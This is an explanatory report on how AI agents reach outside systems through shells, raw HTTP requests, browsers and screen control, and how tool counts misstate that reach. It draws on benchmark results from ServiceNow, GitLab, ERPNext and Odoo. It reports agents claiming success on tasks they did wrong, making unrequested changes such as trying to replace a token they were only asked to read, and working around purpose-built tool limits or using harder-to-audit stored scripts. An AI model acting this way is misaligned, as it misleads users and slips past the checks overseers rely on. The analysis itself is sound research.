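# What AI Agents Can Reach Through Shells, Code, Browsers and Computer Use

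## What does it mean for an AI agent to reach a system?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and continuing towards a goal. With the right connections, an agent can move a meeting in a user's calendar, while a chatbot that can only write text can just explain how to do it. People who deploy agents, and the officials and security staff who worry about them, want to know how much software a given agent can act on. One way to estimate this is to count the connections that developers have built between agents and particular services. This can underestimate what agents can act on, because they can also work through a command line, a web browser or an ordinary screen without a purpose-built connection to each service.

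### The agent loop and its tools

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI. The program around the model sends it a prompt containing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. If it requests a call, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model writes a closing message and control returns to the user.

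The model only produces text, and anything that happens outside it happens because the surrounding program carried out a call. A tool is a function that the program offers for this purpose, with a name, a description and a set of inputs. Bolin gives a sample list of four tools: a shell (which runs typed commands on the computer), a tool for updating the task's plan, a web search and a weather forecast. Each is a single entry in the list, but the forecast tool accepts only a latitude and a longitude and can only fetch forecasts, while the shell accepts any command and can install software, edit files or send a request to a remote server, if the machine allows it.

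The forecast tool is narrow-purpose because it performs a fixed set of operations on one service. The shell, code interpreters, web browsers and computer use are general-purpose. Code interpreters run programs that the model writes. Computer use means operating software as a person does, and Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation describes it as screenshot, mouse and keyboard control of a desktop.

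### Integrations, and why people count them

Most large online services have an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that the service accepts from other programs. A calendar service, for instance, accepts a request to change the time of an event. A model can use the API through a tool made for the purpose, but somebody has to write that tool first. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* argued for a common standard because every new data source needed its own custom implementation. That standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), is now the main open one for offering tools to agents, and the MCP project compares it to a USB-C port. A program that offers tools in the standard form is called an MCP server, and any compatible agent can use it.

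An integration is a tool or set of tools built to connect agents to one named service. Google, for example, runs a dedicated MCP server for each Workspace product, including Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The Calendar server has nine tools, according to Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server*. Agents can use them to list calendars, suggest times, respond to invitations, and list, search, fetch, create, update and delete events.

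Developers publish MCP servers on public sites such as GitHub, which makes them easy to count. Stein (2026), in the full paper *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued about 177,000 public tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* explains the method for lay readers. Stein says that tools define an agent's "action space", the set of actions it can take in the world, and treats growth in the number of tools as growth in that space.

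Stein sorts the tools by generality, by what they do and by the stakes of the work they support. Stein also calls the results a lower bound and concedes that the method cannot classify what agents do with general-purpose tools. It would therefore be unfair to attribute to Stein the crudest version of the practice, which treats the number of integrations alone as a fair estimate of how many systems agents can affect.

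Anthropic described a goal that conflicts with that claim when it wrote about its computer use work in 2024. It wanted models that could use "essentially any piece of software as instructed" without depending on bespoke tools. If a service has a web page and the agent has a browser, the agent may not need an integration. Vendors also provide more than one way to reach their systems. Google, for example, also offers a command-line interface for Workspace, which an agent can run from a shell. A browser published as an MCP server adds one to the count, just as a weather server does, even though the browser can reach many more services.

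The objection is weaker than it seems, however. An agent with a browser can open any bank's front page, but it can't get past the login form without a password. The phrase "any software" therefore overstates what such an agent can affect, about as badly as a count of its integrations might understate it.

### Three conditions

An agent's reach is the set of operations on outside systems for which it has a means of acting, a network path and authority.

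- A *means of acting* is a tool, narrow or general, through which the agent can express the operation.
- A *network path* is a connection over which the request can travel from wherever the tool runs to the system in question.
- *Authority* is whatever makes the system accept the request when it arrives.

Authority usually comes from a credential: a password, a key, an API token (a string that a program sends to show on whose behalf it acts) or the cookie that keeps a browser logged in. Some operations, such as reading a public web page, are open to anyone and need no credential, so the condition holds trivially for them.

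This report defines reach by operation rather than by system, because "the agent can reach the calendar" doesn't specify whether the agent can read the calendar, edit it or delete everything in it. An agent's authority here means what it is technically able to do, not what it should be allowed to do. If somebody left a working token in a file that the agent can read, the agent has the authority that comes with the token, whether or not anyone meant it to.

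Much of an agent's reach comes from its environment, meaning the machine, files, installed software, network access and approval rules it runs with. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) treats the environment as the source of an agent's authority in cloud systems, where agents inherit stored credentials, rights to execute commands and access to internal services. NIST, the US standards institute, reached a similar view after a workshop with about 140 experts. Its *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* says the limits on an agent's actions depend on the permissions of its tools and the environment in which it acts. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) lists nine kinds of resource that a tool call may affect, including files, browser sessions, credentials and cloud infrastructure, and notes that one call can affect several. For example, a coding agent that saves a file to a shared repository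 may start an automatic process that changes a live website.

### Moving a meeting

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's project meeting to Friday. Normally, the agent finds the event, calls Google's update tool with the new time, and the meeting moves. Each of the three conditions can fail while the other two hold.

The means of acting can be missing even when the user's account has full editing rights and the connection works. If whoever set up the agent gave it only the tools that list and search events, it can find the meeting but not move it. Administrators create this situation on purpose. OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* explains that in managed workspaces, a ChatGPT administrator controls which Drive actions ChatGPT has available. This works well on an agent that has no other tools. But an agent that also has a shell, an open connection and a usable token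 could write its own HTTP request to the calendar's API, so withholding the update tool would change little.

If the agent has a code interpreter and a valid token but runs on a machine without internet access, even a correct request won't reach the calendar. OpenAI hosts sandboxes, or closed-off workspaces where agents run code, for developers. Their network access can be open (the default), closed, or restricted to a list of at most 100 exact host names. Under the restricted setting, the agent can't reach the calendar if the calendar's host name isn't on the list.

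*ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests* describes this kind of failure, which a user ran into in July 2026. ChatGPT repeatedly wrote Python code to fetch pages of Apple's documentation, but the code ran in a sandbox that could not even look up Apple's address. A different programming library would not have helped, since every library ran inside the same isolated machine. ChatGPT then switched to its web search tool, which worked.

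The same agent, in the same conversation, had a path to the web through one tool and none through another, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the agent" has network access. All three conditions have to hold along a single route. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, for example, covers only its own shell, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. An agent whose shell is offline might therefore still move the meeting through Google's server.

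An agent can also have a tool but lack the authority to use it. When a user connects an application to a Google account, the user approves scopes, which state what the application may do with which data. Google has one scope for viewing events on all of a user's calendars and another for viewing and editing them. If the user approved only the viewing scope, the agent can still call the update tool, but Google will refuse the request. In *The Google Calendar OAuth consent screen does not present the sensitive scopes*, a developer posting as Rain described an application that could not write events and got an insufficient-scope error. The forum reply suggested that Rain had probably granted read-only access.

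Counting tools is an especially poor way to measure reach when agents have the same tools but different permissions. Google exposes the same toolset whichever supported way an agent signs in, but the agent's scopes determine which calls succeed. Two agents can therefore have the same nine calendar tools, while one can delete every event its user can edit and the other can only view events.

Approval rules also affect what an agent can reach. Google's servers require the user to confirm sensitive actions, including changes to shared calendar events. The project meeting is therefore within the agent's reach when the user is there to approve the change, but not in a job that runs unattended overnight, because Google lets unattended integrations perform only actions that need no interactive approval. The model, tools and account are the same in both cases. It seems best to treat approval as part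 of the environment and to state an agent's reach together with the approvals it depends on.

### Three ways into Google Drive

In Stein's example, ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive files in three ways: through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if the user provides the Google login, or through code execution if the user provides API tokens. Only the dedicated tool is an integration, so a count of integrations would miss access through the browser and code execution.

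Stein mentions credentials only for the browser and the code, but the dedicated tool needs them too. To connect it, the user signs in to Google and approves permissions. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT cannot use files that the connected account cannot open. An action enabled in ChatGPT still fails if the company's Google administrator has blocked the matching scope. All three ways therefore need authorization from Google, but only the dedicated tool needs an integration.

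In a browser, an agent's authority is a logged-in session. The user of ChatGPT's agent takes over the browser to log in and then hands back control, and OpenAI notes that the cookies persist from one session to the next. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a newer version in which the password goes straight to the browser, so the agent can act in the account without the model ever seeing the password. An agent therefore "holds" a credential when its tools can use it, whether or not the model can read it.

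Code with a token is the least reliable of the three, because whether it works depends on where the code runs. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found in January that ChatGPT's own container blocked all general outbound requests from user code, although it let package managers fetch software through internal proxies. A script there could not have reached Google Drive, even with a valid token. The same script and token could connect to Google from one of the sandboxes OpenAI hosts for developers, with the default network setting.

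### What reach leaves out

An agent's reach is different from its skill. An agent with permission to move a meeting may still move the wrong one or get the time zone wrong. How often it completes such tasks is its success rate, which a better model can raise without adding any operations to the agent's reach. However skilled the model is, its request to move the meeting will be refused if it has only a read-only token. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) draws a similar distinction between a system's capabilities and its "affordances", the opportunities for affecting the world that are available to it, and treats permissions as a way of narrowing what an affordance allows. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because what counts as a means of acting depends on some minimum of competence. A shell is a means of changing a calendar only for a model that can write the request. Above that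 minimum, reach and skill can vary separately.

An agent does not necessarily use all the access it has. It may hold full editing rights over a calendar for a year and only read out the day's appointments. Evidence on use is also incomplete. Stein's download figures, for example, show that somebody installed a server, but not whether an agent ever called its tools.

An agent that can perform many operations is not necessarily dangerous. An agent that can edit a thousand private drafts has more operations open to it than one that can make a single kind of bank transfer, but most people would worry more about the transfer. Stein points out that a large action space is not in itself a harm, and the experts at NIST's workshop proposed asking how severe a tool's possible harms are and whether its actions are reversible. Those questions concern an operation's effects, which can differ even when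 the tool and the kind of permission are the same, as when an agent deletes a lunch from a personal calendar or a hearing from a court's shared one.

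## How can an agent act on software that nobody connected to it?

Google built the tools that an agent would use to move a meeting, but companies also run plenty of software that has no tools for agents. Suppose an employee asks an agent to order ten monitors through a purchasing system that has web pages for staff and an API for other programs, but no integration for agents. The agent's machine can connect to the system, and the agent can use a login or token that allows it to place orders. Of the three conditions for reach, only the means of acting is missing. The agent can act through a shell, a web request it writes itself, a browser or control of the screen.

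### Shells and code interpreters

A shell tool's main input is the text of a command, and it returns whatever the command printed, including error messages. Anthropic's *Bash tool* describes one for Bash, a common shell. The tool can run any command and keeps its state between commands, so a file the agent writes in one step is there for the next. It also gives access to environment variables, the named settings that an operating system passes to programs, where developers often keep access tokens.

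In an example from Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation, an agent uses three commands to install a library for making web requests, write a short script that fetches a joke from a public web service, and run the script. The agent wrote its own client for the service, so nobody had to build a tool for it first. It could write a client for a different service in the same way.

Ordering the monitors would take longer, mostly because the agent doesn't know the system yet. It might first check whether the machine has a command-line program for purchasing. Many such programs print a summary of their options when run with `--help`, so the agent can learn how to use an unfamiliar one. If there is no such program, the agent can install a general library and write a few lines of code to connect to the system and list its record types. It can then use those to find the product and supplier and create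 the order.

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) set up a fictional company to test an agent in Odoo, a system firms use for purchasing, sales, stock and staff records. They filled it with products, vendors and price lists. The agent's only tool was a shell. It also had database credentials, a workspace for temporary files and basic examples of five of Odoo's data models, but no full documentation, so it had to query the system to learn the rest. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the agent scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios, which included choosing the cheapest vendor and creating sales orders. Ivanov and colleagues note that such work would typically require dedicated integrations.

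The agent could correct its coding mistakes because a bad import, a malformed request or a misnamed field produced an error message from Odoo or the programming language, but mistakes about the business produced no error. When the task said to buy only from American vendors, the agent wrote code that searched the vendors' names for words such as "American" and "Northern", although Odoo has a country field for each vendor. In another run, it assumed that water-damaged circuit boards must be in a fridge, searched for a fridge in the stock records, found nothing and concluded that somebody had already thrown the boards away. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the task correctly. An agent ordering monitors through a shell could therefore order the wrong ones and still get a normal confirmation.

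A code interpreter takes a program instead of a command and returns the program's output or error message. Programs can start commands and commands can start programs, so a shell and a code interpreter can do much the same things on the same machine. But they often run on different machines. A shell usually runs on the user's computer or on a server that the user's company controls, while OpenAI's Code Interpreter runs on a computer that OpenAI hosts. A hosted machine may be unable to connect to an internal purchasing system.

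The agent spends most of its steps on this route exploring. Once it has found the right records and fields, a single script can check the price, place the order and read it back. Neither tool can directly control a program that accepts input only through its own window, with no commands, files or network interface that another program could use.

### Writing the web request by hand

Many APIs use HTTP, the protocol by which browsers fetch web pages. An HTTP request is text, so an agent with a shell or a code interpreter can write one itself. Anthropic's developer documentation includes an example request to its own model service. It consists of an address, three header lines (the data format, the caller's key and the API version) and a body with the content. A server processes such a request in the same way whether a developer's integration or a language model composed it.

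In Anthropic's example, the key appears only as the name of an environment variable, and the shell fills in the value when it runs the command, so the model doesn't have to see the key.

To order the monitors, the agent first needs to know what the purchasing system accepts. It can search for the documentation, and some APIs also publish a machine-readable list of their addresses and fields. The agent then drafts a request with a product number and a quantity, attaches the token and sends it. Suppose the server replies with status code 400, meaning it could not process the request as written, and a message that there is no field called "quantity". The agent checks the documentation, finds that the field is called "product_qty" and tries again. This time the server returns code 201, for "created", and an order number, which the agent can use to fetch the order and check it.

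A 401 means that the server doesn't accept the caller's credentials, and a 403 usually means that it has identified the caller but refuses the request. Renaming fields won't fix either error. The codes therefore roughly separate failures that a more skilled model could fix from those that only a change in authority could fix. The separation is rough because some services return a 404, "not found", for a record that the caller has no right to see, to avoid revealing that the record exists.

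Skill matters on this route. In the Odoo experiment, Ivanov and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 made business plans at least as good as Claude's, but it had more trouble writing correct API calls and scored lower overall.

With good documentation, the agent might place the whole order in five or six calls. Without it, the agent can look at how the system's own web page places an order, because clicking the "order" button usually makes the page send an HTTP request. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* has an optional function that lists the requests a page has made, with their methods, addresses and status codes. That would give the agent the address that orders are sent to, but not what an order has to contain.

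The authority can also come from the browser. In *What if you don't need MCP at all?*, software developer Zechner (2025) describes writing a program to collect data from a website under his own login. The program needed login cookies that scripts running inside the page cannot read. Zechner took less than a minute to instruct Claude to build a tool that extracted them. With these cookies, a program outside the browser can make requests as the logged-in user.

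An agent can't use raw requests to reach software that doesn't listen for them, such as a desktop program that keeps its data in a local file. Raw requests also work badly for reading pages that build their content with JavaScript after loading, because the server's first reply may contain almost none of that content. Anthropic recommends browser control for these pages.

### Controlling a browser

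With browser control, the model can work from the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers and other assistive software. It contains the page's links, buttons and text boxes with their labels. In Anthropic's example, the model calls one function to open a page and another to read it. The second returns lines such as `textbox "Search docs" [ref_3]`, and the model can then click or fill in that box by giving the reference.

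On the purchasing site, the agent would open the catalogue page and find the search box in the outline. It could then send three calls together to click the box, type "monitor" and press Enter. The program around the model runs them in order and stops at the first failure, since the later calls depend on the earlier ones. After reading the results page, the agent would set the quantity to ten, add the monitors to the basket and submit the order. On a simple site this might take a dozen calls in five or six turns, and each new form or confirmation page would add more.

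References work only until the page changes. Playwright, a browser automation project whose MCP server also works from the accessibility tree, returns an error when a reference is out of date and suggests capturing a new snapshot. An agent that adds an item to the basket may have to read the page again before it can click "Submit".

The alternative is to send the model a screenshot and let it click at a given point. Anthropic advises developers to prefer references where the page has a usable tree, because a reference still leads to the right button after the layout shifts, and because reading the tree often uses fewer tokens, the units in which models process text and images. But if the purchasing site draws its catalogue as an image, or displays another computer's desktop inside the page, the tree may have no labelled button for a reference to point to, and the agent then has to use screenshots.

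Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes drop-down menus that don't appear in screenshots of a page because the operating system draws them outside it. The model seems to be failing at the task when it actually can't see the menu. It can still choose an option with the keyboard or by running JavaScript in the page.

A browser is convenient for an agent because it may already be logged in. Zechner's script for starting Chrome has an option that copies his normal profile, including its cookies and logins, into the agent's browser. Playwright's server keeps logins between sessions by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can connect to the user's own Chrome through an extension. If the employee is logged in to the purchasing system in that browser, the agent may be able to order the monitors without anyone creating a token for it.

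The same browser may also be logged in to the employee's email and bank, which the task doesn't need. If a task requires a logged-in session, Anthropic recommends using a separate account with few privileges and having a person confirm actions that change the account.

An agent that controls only a browser can't operate a desktop program, or a service with no web page of its own, unless some web page gives access to it.

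### Controlling the whole screen

Now suppose the purchasing system is an old Windows program with no web pages and no API. A person has to fill in its forms on screen, and an agent with screen control can do it in much the same way.

The program around the model sends it a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as a click at a point 640 pixels from the left and 60 from the top, and the program carries it out and returns a new screenshot. Anthropic's computer use tool offers 17 such actions, including clicking, typing and zooming in on part of the screen. To order the monitors, the model might click "New order", type the product code, move to the next box, type "10" and then ask for a screenshot to check that the text is in the right boxes. It can send several of these actions together, as it can with a browser.

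None of this depends on how the purchasing program works inside or on training with that program. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that the company trained its first computer use model on just a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to others. Teaching the model to count pixels accurately was critical, because it had to work out how far to move the cursor.

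Developers usually shrink screenshots to fit the model's limits and must then scale the model's coordinates back up. If they forget, every click misses in the same direction. Shrinking also loses detail. According to Anthropic, a 16-pixel checkbox on a very high-resolution display ends up about five pixels wide in a 1280-by-720 image. The model also receives only a series of still images, which Anthropic compared in 2024 to a flipbook. If the purchasing program briefly displays "Order rejected" between two screenshots, the model may miss it.

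Screen control can also take many steps. When Anthropic released it, companies tried it on tasks that required dozens and sometimes hundreds. Anthropic estimates that each screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so an order that needed 40 screenshots would use 40,000 to 72,000 tokens on images alone, while the equivalent HTTP request is a few lines of text.

The desktop must be switched on and unlocked, with the program installed. The agent also needs permission to see the screen and send input. It cannot directly operate a server that doesn't appear on that desktop. But it can type commands if the desktop has a terminal, and it can use a browser if there is one, such as the Firefox included in Anthropic's reference setup for developers. An agent whose only listed tool is screen control may therefore be able to use every other route in this section, though more slowly.

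### Why a few tools allow so many operations

An agent can run several shell commands in a row or make several calls to narrow-purpose tools, but a shell usually allows far more combinations. A Linux machine with 200 commands allows 200³, or 8 million, sequences of three, while the nine tools on Google's Calendar server allow 9³, or 729. Most of the 8 million shell sequences would do nothing useful, however, and the number of combinations is not the main difference between a shell and narrow-purpose tools.

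All 729 sequences act on Google Calendar. A shell command, by contrast, takes file names, web addresses and whole programs as inputs, so the same command can act on a different system each time. A command that sends web requests can place the order for monitors in one call and get a delivery date from a courier's API in the next, but the tool list shows only "shell" for both.

With a shell, the agent can also send one command's output straight to a file or into another command. Zechner complains that results from an MCP server, by contrast, have to pass through the model's context, the text it is currently working from, before the agent can save them or combine them with anything else. Agent programs usually call MCP tools this way, though they could be built differently. Suppose the employee wants a new monitor for everyone whose current one is more than five years old, a job so specific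 that nobody would think to publish a tool for it. A short script can go through a list of 3,000 devices, compare the dates and place one order per office, without the model having to read the list.

An agent can also extend what it is able to do. Zechner controls Chrome through small scripts that the agent runs from a shell, so new scripts don't add to the agent's number of tools. He started with four scripts, which start the browser, open a page, run JavaScript in it and take a screenshot. When he needed to do something else, such as extract cookies, he added another script.

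The number of tools on a browser server doesn't measure how many sites an agent can reach. Zechner found 21 tools on Playwright's MCP server in November 2025, and Playwright now advertises more than 70. The larger set includes tools for recording video and simulating network traffic, which are useful for testing websites, but a browser with 21 tools could already open any site on its network.

An agent that writes its own requests bypasses the checks in purpose-built tools. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a banking agent with separate tools for reading a balance, withdrawing, depositing and transferring money, each of which checks for prohibited transactions. An ordering tool could likewise refuse any order over $5,000, but if the agent writes its own request, that limit applies only if the purchasing system enforces it. In the Odoo experiment, the system rejected badly formed entries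 but did not flag orders that broke company policy.

### How these routes arrived in products

Agents could run code before they could operate a screen. OpenAI already had Code Interpreter when Anthropic launched computer use. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, noted that OpenAI provided the computer, while Anthropic left that to the developer. Coding agents with a shell became popular during 2025. Ivanov and colleagues date Claude Code's launch to May of that year and report that it had over 4.4 million weekly downloads when they wrote. People also used such agents for non-programming work such as tax preparation, and Anthropic renamed its Claude Code development kit the "Agent SDK".

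Anthropic released computer use as a public beta on October 22, 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called Claude 3.5 Sonnet the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta, and said the aim was to teach the model general computer skills instead of making a specific tool for each task. It also called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and said that scrolling, dragging and zooming were still difficult for the model. The tool has since left beta on Anthropic's own API.

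Microsoft followed in April 2025 with an early-access version for Copilot Studio, its product for building business agents, as cxm.world's *Microsoft Copilot Studio’s AI reaches the desktop* (2025) reported. Microsoft said that agents could work with "any system that has a graphical user interface", though the agents would still need a login for many of these systems. Microsoft later released a public preview and suggested using it to fill out forms in applications without an API.

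GitHub, which Microsoft owns, added these abilities to its Copilot agents one at a time. *Copilot coding agent now has its own web browser* (2025) announced on July 2 that the agent had a browser by default, through Playwright's MCP server. The stated purpose was to let the agent open the web application it was changing, reproduce bugs and check its own work.

On October 1, 2026, GitHub (2026) released computer use for Copilot's command-line program and desktop app on macOS and Windows, which lets Copilot control desktop programs. Copilot can read what an application displays, click, type, scroll, drag and carry a task from one application to another. GitHub says this works with older software that has no API, command-line interface or MCP integration. In its demonstration, Copilot works through an expense report in the Safari browser. The feature was still in public preview on October 28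 (GitHub, 2026).

An agent that can operate any window still needs permission to do so. Copilot asks the user for approval before it controls an application, unless the user has chosen to always allow that application. On a Mac, the user also has to let it record the screen and use the system's accessibility controls. An organization can switch the feature off for everyone.

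## Does a longer list of tools let an agent do more?

An employee whose agent already has a shell could connect the agent to an MCP server for the purchasing system. The agent would then have perhaps several dozen tools instead of one, but it might not be able to do more. The new tools might only repeat what it could already do from the shell, or they might cover so little of the purchasing system that an agent with only those tools could not place an order. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers tested this by giving agents the same tasks with different sets of tools.

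### Three kinds of agent on 729 tasks

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agent on 729 office tasks. Of these, 330 were on ServiceNow, which companies use to run IT support; 192 were on GitLab, which hosts software projects; and 207 were on ERPNext, open-source software for sales, stock and accounts. Typical tasks were ordering a laptop with certain options, opening an issue and creating a sales invoice.

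The MCP agent had the tools from an open-source MCP server for the platform. The browser agent had the same 21 tools from Playwright's server on every platform. The terminal agent had a shell and a file system, and sent its own requests to the platform's API. The researchers ran each kind of agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all leading models of early 2026. A program checked each result against the platform's data, so an agent could not pass just by reporting success. The table gives the range of success rates across the four models.

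| Platform | Tools on the MCP server | MCP agent | Browser agent | Terminal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 11.5–18.5% | 62.1–77.6% | 73.6–79.1% |
| GitLab | 81 | 45.2–48.9% | 81.4–84.6% | 71.3–80.2% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 55.6–68.9% | 61.8–81.6% | 67.6–76.8% |

The MCP agent came last on every platform with every model. The terminal and browser agents completed similar numbers of tasks overall, but the terminal agent cost much less. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it averaged $0.09 per task, compared with $0.69 for the browser agent.

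One of the ServiceNow tasks was to order an iPad Pro. The MCP agent found the iPad in the catalogue, had no tool for ordering it and created a support ticket instead. The browser agent got lost in the page's nested frames. The terminal agent sent badly formatted requests and tried API addresses that didn't exist. It then wrote its request to a file, tried other addresses and placed the order.

The number of tools on a server did not reliably predict how well the MCP agent did. The ServiceNow and GitLab servers have almost the same number, but the agent's success rate was roughly three times as high on GitLab. It came closest to the terminal agent on ERPNext, whose server has only seven tools. Those tools are unusually flexible, and one of them can create any type of document that ERPNext stores, such as a customer, an invoice or a project. On the 126 ERPNext tasks that involved creating something,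 the MCP agent averaged 64.9% and the terminal agent 64.1%. On the 50 ServiceNow tasks that involved filling in a form to create a record, the MCP agent averaged 2.0% and the terminal agent 89.0%.

The ServiceNow server provides 83 tools, although its configuration file lists 93. Eleven of those have no code behind them, and the server adds one of its own. The GitLab server has another 26 tools that are off by default, including the ones for milestones. A count based on the configuration or the source code would therefore have included tools that the two agents could not call.

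### Why the terminal agent did better

Three platforms are too few to show that flexible tools caused the better results on ERPNext, since the platforms also differ in many other ways. Bechard and colleagues therefore ran two more comparisons.

The researchers first looked at tasks for which the MCP agent had no tool. The ServiceNow server has no tool to order from the catalogue, open a particular page, read a dashboard chart, act as another user, or handle hardware assets or problem records. These jobs account for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. When the researchers counted only the 444 tasks across all three platforms that every kind of agent had the means to perform, the MCP agent's overall success rate rose from 33–39% to 52–60%, while the terminal agent's stayed at 73–79%.

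Part of that rise comes from a change in the mix of tasks. ERPNext, the MCP agent's best platform, supplies 44% of the 444 tasks but only 28% of the full set. On ServiceNow, the MCP agent with Sonnet 4.6 scored 11.5% on the full set and 24.2% on the reduced set, where the terminal agent scored 75.8%. These percentages imply that the terminal agent with Sonnet completed about 205 more tasks than the MCP agent on the full ServiceNow set. About 143 of that lead came from tasks for which the MCP server had no tool, and about 62 from tasks for which it had one.

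An agent can have the right tool and still fail because the tool lacks a field that the task requires. A tool for creating incidents may offer a handful of fields, although the API behind it accepts dozens. The MCP agent can't set the missing fields, but the terminal agent can include any field the API accepts because it writes its own request.

In the other comparison, a single tool replaced the whole list. The agent gives it a method (such as "read" or "create"), an address, search terms and a body. The tool sends these to the platform's API with the login attached and returns the reply. The agent could not use a shell, access files or run programs, but it still completed 72.6% of the ServiceNow tasks with Sonnet 4.6 and 79.5% with Opus 4.6, compared with 11.5% and 16.1% with the 83 tools. Across all three platforms, it did about as well as the terminal agent (73.5% against 72.7% with Sonnet,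 79.2% against 78.7% with Opus) and cost less.

The terminal agent therefore led mainly because it could send any request the API accepts, which the MCP agent could not do. An agent can get that freedom from a terminal or from a single well-designed tool, so the terminal itself does not explain most of the lead. The terminal agent used the shell mostly to write requests by hand. With Sonnet on ServiceNow, 97.3% of its tool calls ran `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests. Access to documentation made little overall difference, which suggests that the models already knew these APIs or could work them out from the replies.

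The terminal still has advantages that these tasks hardly tested. The agent with the general API tool can't loop over records in a script, save large results to a file or upload files in formats that the tool doesn't support. More importantly for reach, somebody has to set up the general API tool for each platform, with that platform's address and login. An agent with a shell doesn't need a new tool for each new service, though it still needs a network path and a credential.

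The idea that agents do better when they compose their own actions predates these products. Ivanov and colleagues cite CodeAct, a 2024 agent that acted by writing Python. They report that its success rate on non-coding tasks was 20% higher than that of agents making tool calls in text or JSON, a structured data format. But the general API tool also takes structured calls, and it matched the terminal. At least on these tasks, the range of operations a call could express seems to have mattered more than its format.

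A long list of narrow tools can also include one that is, in effect, a code interpreter. The ServiceNow server's 83 tools include some for managing "script includes", pieces of code that ServiceNow stores and runs on its own servers. On 12 tasks, the MCP agent created a script include and used it to get data that no other tool offered. Bechard and colleagues note that the code runs with the privileges of the agent's credential and that this workaround is harder to audit than an ordinary API request.

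### Where an API was not enough

On ten ServiceNow tasks, the agent had to act as another user, which the platform allows administrators to do. The terminal agent failed all of them with every model, while the browser agent averaged 95%. The terminal agent found what looked like the right address and got a reply with code 200, which normally means success, but nothing changed. ServiceNow keeps track of the switch in the browser's cookies, and none of the terminal agents saved those cookies and sent them back. The browser agent needed only two clicks to switch users. Since a program can store and send cookies, these tasks may have been within the terminal agent's reach, but it lacked the skill to complete them.

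Flow Designer, ServiceNow's drag-and-drop editor for automated workflows, seems to be beyond a terminal agent's reach. Bechard and colleagues asked for a workflow that would look up one employee's urgent incidents every day and email him the details. A browser agent built it in the editor, but a terminal agent had no reliable way to do so, however good the model, because the platform's public API doesn't offer this function. The researchers consider such cases uncommon, and their 729 tasks include none, so the results somewhat overstate how much a terminal agent can do.

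With Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, the browser agent completed 51 tasks that the terminal agent failed, and the terminal agent completed 55 that the browser agent failed. Some of this difference is luck, since an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Still, choosing the right agent for every task would have given a success rate of 89.1%, more than 15 points above either agent alone.

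Some studies have given one agent both kinds of access. *Beyond Browsing* (Song et al., 2025) tested this on WebArena, a set of realistic test websites. As Bechard and colleagues summarise it, agents with API access beat agents that could only browse, and agents with both did best. In the ServiceNow study, the result depended on the model. With Opus 4.6, the combined agent scored 83.0% on ServiceNow, the highest of any agent there. With Sonnet 4.6, it scored 72.1%, slightly below both the terminal agent and the browser agent, and cost almost four times as much as the terminal agent. Sonnet used the browser for 82% of its calls, although it was instructed to prefer the terminal for work with data. On some filtering tasks, it made 30 to 50 browser calls for something the terminal agent did in a few requests.

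### What the ServiceNow study held fixed

Every agent in the study could connect to its platform, which ran as a test copy, and had working access from the start. The terminal agent's login details were in an environment variable, the browser was already logged in, and the MCP servers and the general API tool attached credentials automatically. The study therefore varied only one of the three conditions for reach, the means of acting. A terminal agent without a credential would presumably have completed almost none of these tasks, and nothing in the results suggests that a shell makes up for missing authority. Bechard and colleagues think such agents should be controlled through the credential rather than the command line.

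The MCP servers may have been unusually weak. The researchers chose popular open-source ones and didn't improve them, in order to test what people can actually install. A server with an ordering tool and complete fields would have done better on ServiceNow. The results therefore show how little a long list of tools can cover, but they don't show that MCP is at fault. The protocol has no rule about how flexible a tool must be, and the general API tool could itself be published on an MCP server.

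All eight authors work for ServiceNow, which makes one of the three platforms and has an interest in companies automating work on it. But they published their code and tasks, and the MCP agent also came last on the two platforms ServiceNow doesn't make. Their ServiceNow and GitLab tasks came from benchmarks that other researchers built for browser agents, so the choice of tasks doesn't obviously favour the terminal.

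Narrow tools had some advantages. The MCP agent's success rate dropped less with weaker models. When two smaller models that anyone can download replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, its overall success rate fell by 5 to 14 points, while the terminal agent's fell by 23 to 31, though the terminal agent remained ahead. Ready-made tools seem to spare a weak model some of the work of finding addresses and composing requests. The MCP agent also made fewer unrequested changes. On tasks that only involved looking up information, it changed something twice in 466 runs, compared with 9 times in 465 for the terminal agent. One of these tasks was to find the token of a news feed, and with three of the four models an agent tried to replace the token instead of just reading it.

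### Two tools for 2,500 endpoints

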